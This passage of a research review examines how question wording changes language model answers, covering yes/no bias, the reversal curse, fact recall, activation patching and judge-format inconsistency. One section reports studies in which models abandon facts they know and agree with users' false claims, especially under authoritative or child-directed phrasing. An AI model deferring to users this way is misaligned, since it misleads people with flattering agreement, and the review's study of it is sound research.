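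The paraphrases could also explain the drop. Navarro Carranza found that some added or omitted information, which automatic checks for length and formatting would not catch. The required answer format also seems to have caused some errors. A 6-point drop is a net loss of about 18 questions in 300, but it is hard to say how likely chance is to produce it without knowing how many answers changed in each direction. Pure chance is less plausible because all four comparisons went the same way, but this doesn't show whether the model is brittle or the paraphrases are faulty. Scoring the replies with a judge and using only paraphrases that people had checked would do more to settle this.

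Even if the drop is real, it belongs to the noise floor and is not a framing effect in the sense used here, because the paraphrases were not meant to change how the question was framed. A framing study that compared each original with one reframed version could mistake a drop of this size for an effect of the frame.

### A small effect or a firm opinion

A change in the decision can also be hard to interpret, because a yes/no answer can have several causes. A model that says yes when asked whether it approves of an action may favour the action, or it may tend to say "yes" or to pick whichever option comes first. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tried to separate these causes in ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The main analysis used 18 moral dilemmas. In each, one course of action breaks a moral rule or causes harm for a greater good, and the other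 follows the rule. In the main test, Huang asked whether the model approved of the first course and, in a separate session, whether it opposed that course. A consistent model that says yes to one question should say no to the other.

Huang describes the answers with the formula

P₊ = σ((θ + *m*)/*s*) and P₋ = σ((θ − *m*)/*s*).

P₊ is the probability that the model endorses the rule-breaking course when endorsing it takes a "yes", and P₋ is the same probability when endorsing it takes a "no". The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability, with 0 giving 50 per cent. The other three symbols describe the model and the dilemma:

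- θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, from −1 (firmly for following the rule) to +1 (firmly for breaking it). To estimate it without a yes/no question, Huang had the model rate how acceptable each course was, using 24 versions of the rating question, and subtracted one average from the other.
- *m* is the model's susceptibility, the distance by which the form of the question shifts its stance. A positive *m* is a pull towards "yes" and a negative *m* a pull towards "no".
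- *s* controls how gradually the answer changes as the stance changes. When *s* is small, even a slight preference produces a nearly certain answer.

If θ = 0.5, *m* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, then under the first wording (θ + *m*)/*s* = 3, and σ(3) is about 95 per cent. Under the second wording, (θ − *m*)/*s* = −1, and σ(−1) is about 27 per cent. The model leans towards the rule-breaking course, but it would usually appear to reject that course if the tester used only the second wording.

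A tester sees the two probabilities and has to work backwards. The log-odds of a probability, L = ln(P/(1 − P)), undoes the logistic function, so L₊ = (θ + *m*)/*s* and L₋ = (θ − *m*)/*s*. Adding and subtracting these gives

θ/*s* = (L₊ + L₋)/2 and *m*/*s* = (L₊ − L₋)/2.

In the example, the log-odds are 3 and −1, so θ/*s* = 1 and *m*/*s* = 2. The wording influences the answer twice as much as the model's own stance does.

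The two probabilities determine only these ratios. A model with θ = 0.1, *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.1 would also produce probabilities of 95 and 27 per cent, although its susceptibility is a fifth as large. Huang therefore needed the separate ratings, which supply θ for each dilemma so that one value of *m* and one of *s* can be fitted to a model's answers across the whole set.

The formula also shows how a test can miss the effect. Suppose this second model, with *m* and *s* unchanged, faces a dilemma on which its stance is 0.8. It endorses the rule-breaking course more than 99.7 per cent of the time under both wordings. A test made up of such dilemmas would show a flip rate near zero, even though the model readily changes its answer on more evenly balanced questions. This may partly explain why Chun and Elkins found almost no effect in cases where a rule decided the answer.

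A small effect was better evidence of robustness for some of the models Huang tested than for others. For GPT-5.4 mini without extended reasoning, the pull of the word "yes" or "no" was close to zero, and 17 of the 18 dilemmas were near the point where the model was undecided, so the test had a good chance of detecting a large effect. Gemini 3 Flash also showed little overall effect, but only three dilemmas were near that point. The fit also suggested that two pulls partly cancelled, one towards "no" and one towards whichever option came first.

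The worked example uses *m* = 1, but the values that Huang treats as reliable only go up to about 0.4 in size. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning had *m* = −0.42 and *s* = 0.38. For a balanced dilemma (θ = 0), these values give a 25 per cent chance of endorsing the rule-breaking course when that takes a "yes" and 75 per cent when it takes a "no". This pull towards "no" largely disappeared when the letters A and B replaced "yes" and "no", which suggests that it came from the words. One could otherwise defend some of it, since a person with no firm view might neither approve nor oppose.

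The formula's ability to predict new answers is less certain. Huang used the values for Haiku to predict its answers to ten further dilemmas. The average gap between the two wordings was predicted to be 44 points and was observed to be 49. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with a correlation of only 0.20 between predicted and observed gaps. The formula also assumes that the wording shifts the stance equally in both directions, and the ratings used to obtain θ vary somewhat with the wording of the rating prompt.

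The way a tester reverses a question can affect the result as much as the model does. When Huang swapped "approve" for "oppose", GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning seemed to favour the affirmative verdict, whatever word or letter expressed it. This preference measured 0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1. When Huang instead replaced the whole question with one about the opposite course of action, the preference fell to 0.13, which was not clearly different from zero.

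Huang avoided much of the difficulty by letting the models state a decision in their own words. Two other models, from different companies, then classified the replies. They agreed on 99.3 per cent of the replies that both scored and never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. The stances they recorded also correlated well with the ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87.

### The same choice with a different probability

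Even an accurately recorded choice does not show how close the model came to choosing differently. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) show how much this can conceal. They studied Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that selects from a list of options and returns a probability for each one instead of writing text. One test used Tversky and Kahneman's choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, in its original form and in an edited version. They framed each version both as gains and as losses, presented the options in both orders, and collected 250 responses for every combination.

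In the edited version, all 1,000 responses favoured the certain option, so the flip rate was zero. But describing the outcomes as losses still lowered the probability assigned to the gamble, by 14.2 points when the certain option came first and by 7.1 points when the gamble came first. Jev's reported confidence implies that the probability fell from about 34 to 20 per cent in the first case and from about 28 to 21 per cent in the second. These shifts didn't change the choice because the gamble never reached 50 per cent.

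The original version hides an even larger shift. Under the loss frame, the share of responses favouring the certain option fell only from 100 to 97 per cent, but the probability assigned to the gamble rose by 32 to 36 points, to around 40 per cent. A slightly more attractive gamble might have reversed most of the choices. Repeating such a test and taking the majority answer, as in FRAGILE, would miss the shift because the majority answer is the same each time.

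People take more risks when a problem describes losses, and Jev's probabilities followed that pattern in the original version but reversed it in the edited one. There was only one scenario of each kind, so almost any detail of the text could explain the difference. Imperatrice and colleagues also did not measure how far a neutral paraphrase would move the probabilities, so the 7 to 14 points may include some ordinary sensitivity to wording. The 250 repetitions make the figures precise for these prompts, but they provide little evidence about other decisions.

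Such shifts matter when software acts on the probability as well as the choice. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the model assigns that option a probability of at least 80 per cent, and otherwise passes it to a person. If a change in wording moves the probability from 83 to 77 per cent, automatic handling is still the model's most probable choice, but the request goes to a person.

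## Facts a model can state under one question and not another

Most of the experiments so far supplied the facts in the prompt, so they could not test the storage reading, the idea that only some wordings can retrieve a stored fact. The best-known retrieval failure is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" can answer questions about A but cannot name A when asked about B.

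### Learning a fact in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on short sentences about celebrities they had invented, so that no model could already know about them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. For 30 of the celebrities, every paraphrase put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, every paraphrase put the description first. The training data also included 30 facts in both orders, to help the model learn that such sentences can be reversed.

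The test used questions and sentence openings that were not in the training data. When the order matched training, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time and the right description 50.0 per cent. The second score was lower partly because a description is harder to match word for word. In the opposite order, the model scored 0.1 per cent on the description-first facts and 0.0 per cent on the name-first facts. Strict scoring doesn't explain these failures. Berglund and colleagues also tested 12 fine-tuned models of four sizes, and none gave the correct name a significantly higher probability than a random name when given the description.

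Models can reverse the same kind of sentence when it is in the prompt, so they are capable of the inference. Berglund and colleagues tentatively suggest that the failure comes from how training changes the weights. A model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" has to predict the film from the name but never the name from the film, so training adjusts what the model associates with the name.

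They also tested real facts by asking GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. GPT-4 identified the parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When asked for the child of each of these parents, it named the celebrity in 33 per cent of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. Because GPT-4 had already got all of these pairs right in the other direction, the drop is from 100 to 33 per cent, not from 79 to 33.

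This test is less conclusive than the one with invented people. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid questions about private individuals. The Llama-1 models, which had no such post-training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child. But a parent's name may belong to many people, which makes the reverse question harder for anyone.

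A question and its reversal have different correct answers, so they are not a matched pair. The reversal curse is therefore evidence about access to stored facts and only indirect evidence about framing. In the experiment with invented celebrities, new wordings in the trained direction usually worked, so success depended on which half of the fact the question supplied. Some relations also can't be reversed. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B", since eagles are birds but not all birds are eagles.

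### One biography or several

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied what a model needs from its training text to answer questions about it. They generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with six sentences giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small transformers on these texts alone, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested the models with the same questions about the other half. The models had already been trained on these people's biographies and on the form of the questions.

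The results depended heavily on how many versions of each biography the model had read.

| Biographies of each person in the training text | Correct answers about the other half (%) |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7 |
| Five, reworded, with sentences in the same order | 41 |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70 |
| Five, reworded and in different orders | 96.6 |

When trained on one biography per person, the model memorised the text almost perfectly but still failed most of the questions. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, but answered only 33 per cent of those correctly. A larger model and more passes over the text did not solve the problem. Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them, so even here wording was not the main obstacle.

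Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out where the model held each fact. They tried to predict all six facts in a biography from the model's activations just before each fact appeared. In the model trained on one biography per person, the probe's accuracy for the employer stayed around 2 per cent, close to guessing, until the last word before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100 per cent. In the model trained on five reworded and reordered versions of each biography, the probe identified all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them. A second type of probe, which used a prompt containing only the person's name, was accurate for roughly the same facts and models as the question test.

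They conclude that the model trained on one biography per person had tied the employer to the sentences before it rather than to the person. It had learned something like "a person with this birthday who went to this university works at Meta". A question that gives only the name lacks the details the model needs to recall the employer.

This is strong evidence for the storage reading. Training on the form of the question did not make the facts available, and the probe found little trace of them when the model saw only the name. A failed probe cannot prove that information is absent. But for the probes that read whole biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li also tried small adjustments to the network, which made no significant difference.

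However, the same experiments show that how a model stores facts depends on its training. When the training text included questions about half of the people from the start, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6 per cent, even with one biography per person. Allen-Zhu and Li also added 100,000 people with five biographies each to a version with more natural biographies, written by a language model. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one each, rose from 10.0 to 76.3 per cent. The varied biographies seem to have taught the model to attach facts to names in general, an effect that general text did not have.

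Whether a model can state a fact when asked therefore depends on how varied its training text was, both about that fact and about similar ones. A famous person's birthplace appears online in many wordings and positions, while an obscure person's may appear in only one. The models in these experiments were tiny by current standards and trained on little besides biographies, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a commercial model would perform. The experiments do show that a model can memorise a fact and still be unable to answer questions about it, even after later training on questions.

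### Newer models and training methods

Researchers tried to remove the reversal curse soon after its discovery. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) improved models' reversal performance by training them on text both forwards and backwards, keeping units such as names intact. Both results suggested that the training method was at least partly responsible for the curse.

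Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a set of sentences about invented celebrities, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The model then had to match a description to one of four names. With the sentences in the prompt, it was nearly always right. After ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model always favoured names it had been trained to produce, so the score reflects this bias as well as any missing link between description and name.

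The failure was less complete when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of categories and properties and replaced the real terms with nonsense words. Models given ordinary fine-tuning had some above-chance success on reversals, perhaps because they could infer the reversed fact from other facts. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may be able to work out that eagles are birds if it has also learned that eagles have wings.

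As a remedy, they also had a language model read the training text in its prompt and write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. On the celebrity test, this raised accuracy to about the level reached with the facts in the prompt. But the improvement may apply only to the facts covered by the added inferences. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) saw the same weakness in the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding inferences about one set of facts gave no measurable benefit on a second set that the model had learned without them.

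Chaudhry and colleagues had more success training the model to recall and combine facts in writing before it answered, and this skill carried over to the second set. The trained model still did much worse on pure reversals than a model with the facts in its prompt. Its partial success came from proposing candidate answers and checking each one in the direction it had learned, which worked around its inability to recall the facts in reverse.

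Other recent work suggests that left-to-right prediction does not make the failure inevitable. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failure to a bias from left-to-right generation rather than difficulty understanding inverse relations, but its models were almost equally accurate in both directions when trained on facts in both orders. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success on reversals from near zero to 50 per cent by changing its fine-tuning data. That result is hard to reconcile with a strict limit, although half of the reversals still failed.

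A model may get better at answering reversed questions without holding the fact in a single form that works in both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model on examples that first showed a fact with some words hidden and then showed it in full. On invented celebrities, this raised reversal accuracy from near zero to 45.0 per cent. When the hidden words never included the name the model would later have to supply, accuracy fell back to zero. The model apparently needed training in producing that name from the rest of the fact.

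Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations for each fact and its reversal. The two were far apart, and a probe trained on the differences could not distinguish fact-reversal pairs from pairs of unrelated facts. They conclude that the model stores the two directions as separate entries. The distance alone is weak evidence, because they measured it just before the model answered, and the two questions have different answers. The probe result is stronger evidence, but a simple classifier could miss a more complex link between the two directions. If they are right, training can get a model to answer in both directions even though its access to the fact still depends on the direction of the question.

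Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on large commercial models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage, either cut off just before the answer or ending in a question. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered four separate questions correctly, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without extended reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third.

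Some of that gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as stored after one success out of two, but as known only after four out of four. The original passage may also help a model guess. But the definitions do not explain why models more often fail to recall stored facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro stored facts from the least visited pages almost as often as those from the most visited (94.5 against 99.5 per cent), but it recalled only 63.3 per cent of the stored facts from the least visited pages, against 84.6 per cent from the most visited. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding, if rarer facts also appear in less varied text.

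The direction of the question still mattered, although far less than in the early experiments. Among stored facts, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent when the question followed the order of the source text and 74 per cent when it reversed that order. Extended reasoning cut the gap from 9 points to 2. These results are closer to what users encounter, but they are not a clean test of the reversal curse because real training text often states a fact in both orders.

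In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any model. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions and merely have trouble recalling it. But a model could also answer correctly after learning the association in only one direction. If it is asked which band played its first gig at a certain club, and "Oasis" is one of the options, it can start from the band and retrieve the club, which is the direction it learned.

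Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in 104 statistical comparisons between questions that stayed close to the source and more natural rewordings. These tests compared overall distributions of scores, so some individual facts may have become easier and others harder. Even so, the results count against the idea that large models typically store facts in a form that only certain wordings can reach. The evidence better supports the claim that access depends on which part of a fact the question supplies and how the fact appeared in training.

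### Knowing the answer and giving it up

A model can also answer wrongly when it has no trouble retrieving the fact. If a user first asserts that London is the capital of France, the model may agree, even though it would otherwise have answered correctly. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested how much this depends on how the user expresses the belief. They paired 3,462 facts with false alternatives and stated each alternative in 19 ways.

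The 19 ways fall under four headings. *Form* includes plain statements, questions, suppositions and commands, such as "Remember that London is the capital of France". *Evidential source* covers appeals to an authority, hearsay and reports of someone else's belief, such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London". *Certainty* contrasts "definitely" with "might", and *tone* ranges from formal or poetic language to the way people talk to small children.

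After each statement, the model answered two yes/no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one. It followed the user if it rejected Paris and accepted London, and kept to its knowledge if it did the reverse. The main measure, the *context-following rate*, is

CFR = *C*/(*C* + *M*),

where *C* is the number of times the model followed the user and *M* the number of times it kept to what it knew. If a model follows 30 statements, resists 50 and gives contradictory answers to 20, its rate is 30/80, or 37.5 per cent. The contradictory answers drop out, so the measure misses statements that confuse a model without persuading it.

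Du and colleagues included a fact only if the model had answered both questions correctly without the user's statement. This filter makes it unlikely that the model lacked the fact or could not retrieve it from the question, though a model guessing at random would still pass a quarter of the time. The Framing QA experiments had no such filter, so their errors include both cases where the model didn't know the fact and cases where it deferred to the user.

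On average across 16 open models, child-directed language, commands, formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals ranked as significantly more persuasive than chance would predict. Counterfactuals, reports of someone else's belief, uncertain statements and questions ranked as significantly less persuasive.

One would expect part of this ranking from a careful reader. "My brother believes" does not commit the speaker to the claim, and "might" signals doubt. "Suppose London is the capital of France" arguably invites the model to answer within the supposition, so "yes" isn't necessarily an error. An appeal to an atlas would be a reason to reconsider if the atlas really contained the claim. The effect of talking to the model as if it were a child is harder to defend, because that tone adds no evidence.

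Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models generally followed false statements less often than smaller ones, but the post-trained Qwen3 models followed them often at every size. Du and colleagues speculate that knowledge is more firmly established in larger models. Smaller models may also have passed the filter by luck more often. Post-training usually reduced context-following, but increased it by about 18 points in Qwen3-8B. Context-following therefore varies with training, and researchers have also tried to train models specifically to avoid it.

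All the statements in the study were false, so a model that ignored users altogether would have looked ideal, even though users are sometimes right when the model is wrong. The statements also came from templates, and the largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to natural conversation or to the largest commercial systems.

The filter shows that the model could retrieve the fact from a plain question, but not whether it retrieved it after reading the user's claim. The model may have retrieved "Paris" and gone along with the user anyway, or the claim may have interfered with retrieval. Both would produce the same answer, so telling them apart requires evidence from the model's activations. Some researchers studying activations have found that a conversation can reverse what a model represents as true.

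## Swapping internal states between two wordings

When two wordings lead to different answers, we can't tell from the answers alone where in the model the difference arose. Activation patching can tell us more, because it changes part of the model's computation while the prompt stays the same. Researchers use it to study several such questions, including whether a model agrees with its user against its own knowledge. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to compare two instructions for multiple-choice questions, one asking for the correct options and the other for the incorrect ones.

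The two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B, answered 4,607 English questions from 17 subjects of MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, and 1,015 Chinese questions from a medical exam. Each question had four options. The support prompt told the model to reason step by step and then "pick out Correct options". The elimination prompt replaced "Correct" with "Wrong". Each prompt also had a second version with slightly different wording, so each model answered every question four times. The models always chose the most probable token.

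Gao and colleagues ended every prompt with a token that neither model had been trained on. The token has no meaning of its own, but through attention its residual-stream vector comes to hold information about the instruction, the question and the options. They padded the instructions to equal length so that the token always had the same position. Differences in length are a common obstacle to patching, because most tokens in one prompt then have no obvious counterpart in the other. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) handles the problem by patching only the last position before the answer.

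Adding the token made almost no difference by itself. GLM gave the highest probability to the right option on 812 of the medical questions without the token and 810 with it. For Qwen, the figures were 882 and 885.

### Finding where the two framings separate

The next step was to find the layers in which the token's vector differs most between the two framings. Gao and colleagues took short runs of neighbouring numbers from the vector and reduced each run to a single number by projecting it onto a direction. They did this once with a random direction and once with the average difference between the framings. If Δᵢ is the result for question *i* under elimination minus the result under support, the separation score is

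*d* = mean(Δ) / standard deviation(Δ).

If Δ averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, *d* is 2, and the difference has the same sign for nearly every question. If Δ averages 0.1 with the same spread, *d* is 0.1, and the two framings are almost indistinguishable. Gao and colleagues averaged the largest absolute scores in each layer and kept the layers that reached at least 80 per cent of the maximum. These were layers 11 to 20 in Qwen and 21 to 40 in GLM. They searched for the layers with 50 training questions and did not use test accuracy to choose them.

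With thousands of numbers in each vector and only 50 questions, some runs would separate any two groups by chance. To check for this, Gao and colleagues shuffled the labels "support" and "elimination" ten times and recalculated the scores. The shuffled scores stayed low in every layer, whereas the true labels produced a clear peak in the middle of the network, so the separation was not due to chance.

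This result is also unsurprising, since the conditioning reading predicts it for any two wordings. Gao and colleagues compared Chinese instructions with English ones, and direct answers with answers given after reasoning, and those pairs were easy to tell apart too.

### What the swap changed

To test whether these vectors influence the answers, Gao and colleagues ran the elimination prompt and saved the added token's vector after each selected layer. They then ran the support prompt for the same question and overwrote the token's vector with the saved one:

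*s*ₖ(support) ← *s*ₖ(elimination), for every selected layer *k*.

The other positions kept their own activations, and the model then wrote its reasoning and answer as usual. The researchers also swapped the activations in the opposite direction. The table gives each result before and after the swap, in per cent. Overlap is the number of questions the model got right under both framings, divided by the number it got right under at least one.

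| Model and questions | Accuracy, support prompt | Accuracy, elimination prompt | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MMLU | 65.52 → 66.53 | 65.38 → 66.31 | 75.46 → 76.63 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, medical | 77.12 → 80.26 | 74.36 → 77.45 | 78.10 → 81.58 |
| GLM-4-9B, MMLU | 66.47 → 69.21 | 68.74 → 72.36 | 72.96 → 78.21 |
| GLM-4-9B, medical | 75.91 → 76.82 | 73.54 → 77.92 | 78.67 → 82.48 |

Overlap changed most for GLM on MMLU. The figures imply that GLM originally answered about 21 per cent of the questions correctly under only one framing, and that the swap reduced this to about 17 per cent. Some of the increase in overlap comes automatically with higher accuracy, since two perfect sets of answers would overlap completely.

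Before the swap, Qwen's accuracy on MMLU was almost the same under both prompts, but it answered about 18 per cent of the questions correctly under only one of them. It is hard to say how much of this is due to framing without knowing how much the sets of correctly answered questions overlap between two versions of the same instruction, which would serve as a noise floor.

The swap is much better evidence that these vectors affect the answers than the separation is. The text and weights stayed the same and there was no random sampling, so the new vectors caused the changes in the answers. It is less clear which information in the vectors was responsible.

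On the medical questions, Qwen scored 77.12 per cent with the support prompt and 74.36 per cent with the elimination prompt, but 80.26 per cent with the support prompt and the elimination vector. If the vector carried whatever makes one framing more successful than the other, the swap should have moved the support prompt's accuracy down towards the elimination prompt's. The transfer was more straightforward in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026), where swapping activations between two contexts of an ambiguous word made the model's predictions resemble those of the donor context, in both directions.

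### Why accuracy rose in both directions

The scoring method is one possible explanation. Each accuracy figure counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right with both versions of an instruction. Suppose the model gets 80 per cent of the questions right with each version. The combined score is 80 per cent if it misses the same questions both times, but 60 per cent if it misses entirely different ones. A swap that made the model's answers under the two versions agree more often could therefore raise the score without improving accuracy on either version. A reply also counts as correct if it marks wrong options as correct alongside the right one, so a change in how many options the model marks could affect the score too.

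Another possibility is that the swapped run gains some of the benefit of asking the question under both framings, since it has the text of one instruction and a vector computed from the other. Gao and colleagues compared the swap with voting on the medical questions. A vote over four unswapped runs, two with each framing, scored 80.20 per cent for Qwen and 78.90 for GLM. Qwen's score was about equal to its better swapped result, and GLM's was higher than both of its swapped results. The comparison favours the four-run vote, because a majority of four can tolerate one wrong answer, unlike a majority of two.

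A fairer comparison is between four swapped runs and four unswapped ones. The swapped runs scored 81.56 per cent for Qwen and 79.49 per cent for GLM, about 14 and 6 more correct answers out of 1,015 than the unswapped runs. Voting does not explain this small advantage, though a difference of 6 questions could easily be chance.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the swap makes the model better at ruling out wrong options. GLM's medical results fit this, since after the swap it ruled out more wrong options on 15.24 per cent of questions and fewer on 11.39 per cent. For Qwen on MMLU, the corresponding figures were nearly equal, at 7.25 and 7.17 per cent. Qwen's accuracy still rose by about a point in each direction of the swap, so something else must have contributed.

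The other controls test whether any change to the vector would have had the same effect. Gao and colleagues replaced it with zeros or with activations drawn at random from those collected at the same layer. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged reply, the median similarity to the original reply was 0.66 with zeros, 0.62 with random activations and 0.88 with the swap. The content of the vector clearly matters. But the swapped activation comes from the same question, while a random one usually comes from a different question. The lower similarity with random activations may therefore reflect lost information about the question rather than the change of framing. The similarity scores also don't measure whether the replies became more accurate.

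A more informative control would take the vector from the second version of the same instruction. If that raised accuracy just as much, the gains would have little to do with support and elimination. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) includes a similar safeguard in a patching test of whether models act on a constraint, using a donor prompt that states the constraint explicitly. To pass, the patch must shift the model's preference between the right answer and a tempting shortcut by more than a set threshold when the constraint applies, but not when it has been removed.

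Two further results give some reason to doubt that the added token reflects what happens with ordinary prompts. When Gao and colleagues removed it and swapped the vector at the last ordinary token of the prompt, the replies barely changed, with a median similarity of 0.98. When they placed the added token before the answer options and swapped its vector there, more than 95 per cent of the replies were incoherent or unusable. Gao and colleagues accept that the effect may depend on the token and its position.

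Swaps had less influence in the layers that separate the framings most clearly than in earlier layers, where the framings are hard to tell apart. Swapping Qwen's vectors in layers 3 to 5 changed the output probabilities by an average of 1.63 on a standard measure of divergence. The average was 1.49 in layers 11 to 20 and 1.00 in layers 13 to 15, near the peak of separation.

Gao and colleagues also steered the model without the added token, along the direction from the elimination instruction to the support instruction. At layer 16 of Qwen, accuracy on the medical questions fell to 22 per cent with a strong push towards elimination and to 24 per cent with an equal push towards support. Both figures are close to chance, so pushes of that size seem to disrupt the model's processing in general. If the direction only controlled which kind of option the model named, a strong push towards elimination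 would have made it choose wrong options almost every time, while a push towards support would have done little harm.

### Whether naming wrong options is the same task

If exactly one option is right, identifying it also identifies the wrong ones. The support and elimination prompts are logically equivalent in that sense, but they are not a strict matched pair because they call for different replies. A model that can't choose between A and B may still be able to rule out C and D. It can then usefully answer the elimination prompt, but it has to guess or list both A and B in reply to the support prompt.

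Results also differed by subject. On high-school mathematics, before any swap, GLM scored 81.42 per cent with the elimination prompt and 62.20 with the support prompt, and Qwen scored 86.92 and 75.00. On philosophy, Qwen did better with the support prompt, by 71.70 to 64.61, so neither prompt is always harder than the other.

The added token is the last thing the model processes before it starts to reply, and by then it must be preparing to list either correct options or wrong ones. The model's state at that token should therefore differ between the two framings even if everything it has retrieved about medicine or law is identical. StateSwap is good evidence that a state shaped by the instruction influences the answers of two fairly small models, but not that these models represent the subject matter differently under the two framings.

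### The same components with different signals

Tracing the computation for individual prompts can show more directly whether a model uses different internal pathways for different wordings. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simple task. A model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". Beginning the sentence with "When John and Mary" instead changes neither the facts nor the answer.

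The method concentrates on attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within each layer. If *x*_d is the vector at the receiving position and *x*_s the vector at the source, a head's raw score for that connection is

*x*_dᵀ Ω *x*_s = Σₖ σₖ (*u*ₖ · *x*_d)(*v*ₖ · *x*_s).

Ω is a matrix fixed by the head's weights, and the right-hand side breaks it into directions *u*ₖ and *v*ₖ with strengths σₖ. Each term is large when the receiving position has a particular feature and the source has a matching one. Since *x*_d is the sum of what earlier components added to the residual stream, Franco and colleagues can calculate how much each component contributes along each direction. They call this contribution a signal.

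They then remove the most influential signals from the calculation one by one until the head's attention to the source falls below a threshold, and they treat the removed signals as the cause of that attention. Working backwards from the answer in this way gives a circuit for a single prompt, made up of the components involved and the signals between them.

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for prompts with both orders of names and 15 surface wordings, such as sentences that begin with "While" or "Then". In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the circuits formed two clear groups based on name order, and surface wording made no visible difference. In Pythia-160M, a research model of similar size, the circuits formed smaller groups based on surface wording.

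Many components took part in both of GPT-2's groups. One head that moves the right name to the output received very different signals depending on whether that name came first or second, a difference that a comparison listing only the active heads would miss. When the name came second, as in "Jack and Kelly… Jack gave a basketball to", four other heads had marked "Kelly" with a feature that Franco and colleagues describe as the second item in a parallel pair. When it came first, that cue was unavailable, and the head relied on more general signs of a repeated structure.

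The descriptions of the signals are tentative because a language model wrote them from examples. In a test of whether each description fitted real examples better than random ones, 63 per cent of descriptions passed for GPT-2 and 31 per cent for the larger Gemma-2 2B. The method also does not trace what caused the feed-forward networks (the small networks that follow attention in each layer) to produce their signals.

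Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the models completed correctly, so all these routes led to the right name and none of the differences between them is a framing effect. GPT-2 was sensitive to name order and Pythia to surface wording, which suggests that this kind of dependence varies with the model and its training and does not follow from the transformer design alone.

### One judgement in two formats

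Models can also contradict themselves when asked for a different kind of answer. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied models that grade text, either on a scale from 1 to 5 or with a label such as "Yes" or "No". In their opening example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. This is a weak example of a contradiction, because 3 is the middle of the scale and could reasonably go with either label.

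Feldhus and colleagues traced the connections that mattered for each answer format, ratings or labels, in five models on tasks such as judging grammar, comparing sentences and rating reviews. They call the part common to both formats the *latent evaluator* and the parts specific to one format the *task formatters*. For grammar judgements in Gemma-3-12B, three of the 17 attention heads they analysed belonged to both formats, nine only to ratings and five only to labels. They attribute the inconsistency between formats to the later, format-specific parts, which can turn the model's single judgement into conflicting answers.

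To test this, they saved the evaluator's activations from a prompt with a top rating and inserted them into a label prompt that would normally produce a negative answer. If the evaluator carries the judgement, the label should become positive. In Qwen2.5-7B, the label became positive in at least 99 per cent of cases on four of the five tasks. But in Llama-3.1-8B the rate was never above 25 per cent, and in Gemma-3-27B it was 96.8 per cent for sentence similarity and at most 5.3 per cent for the other tasks.

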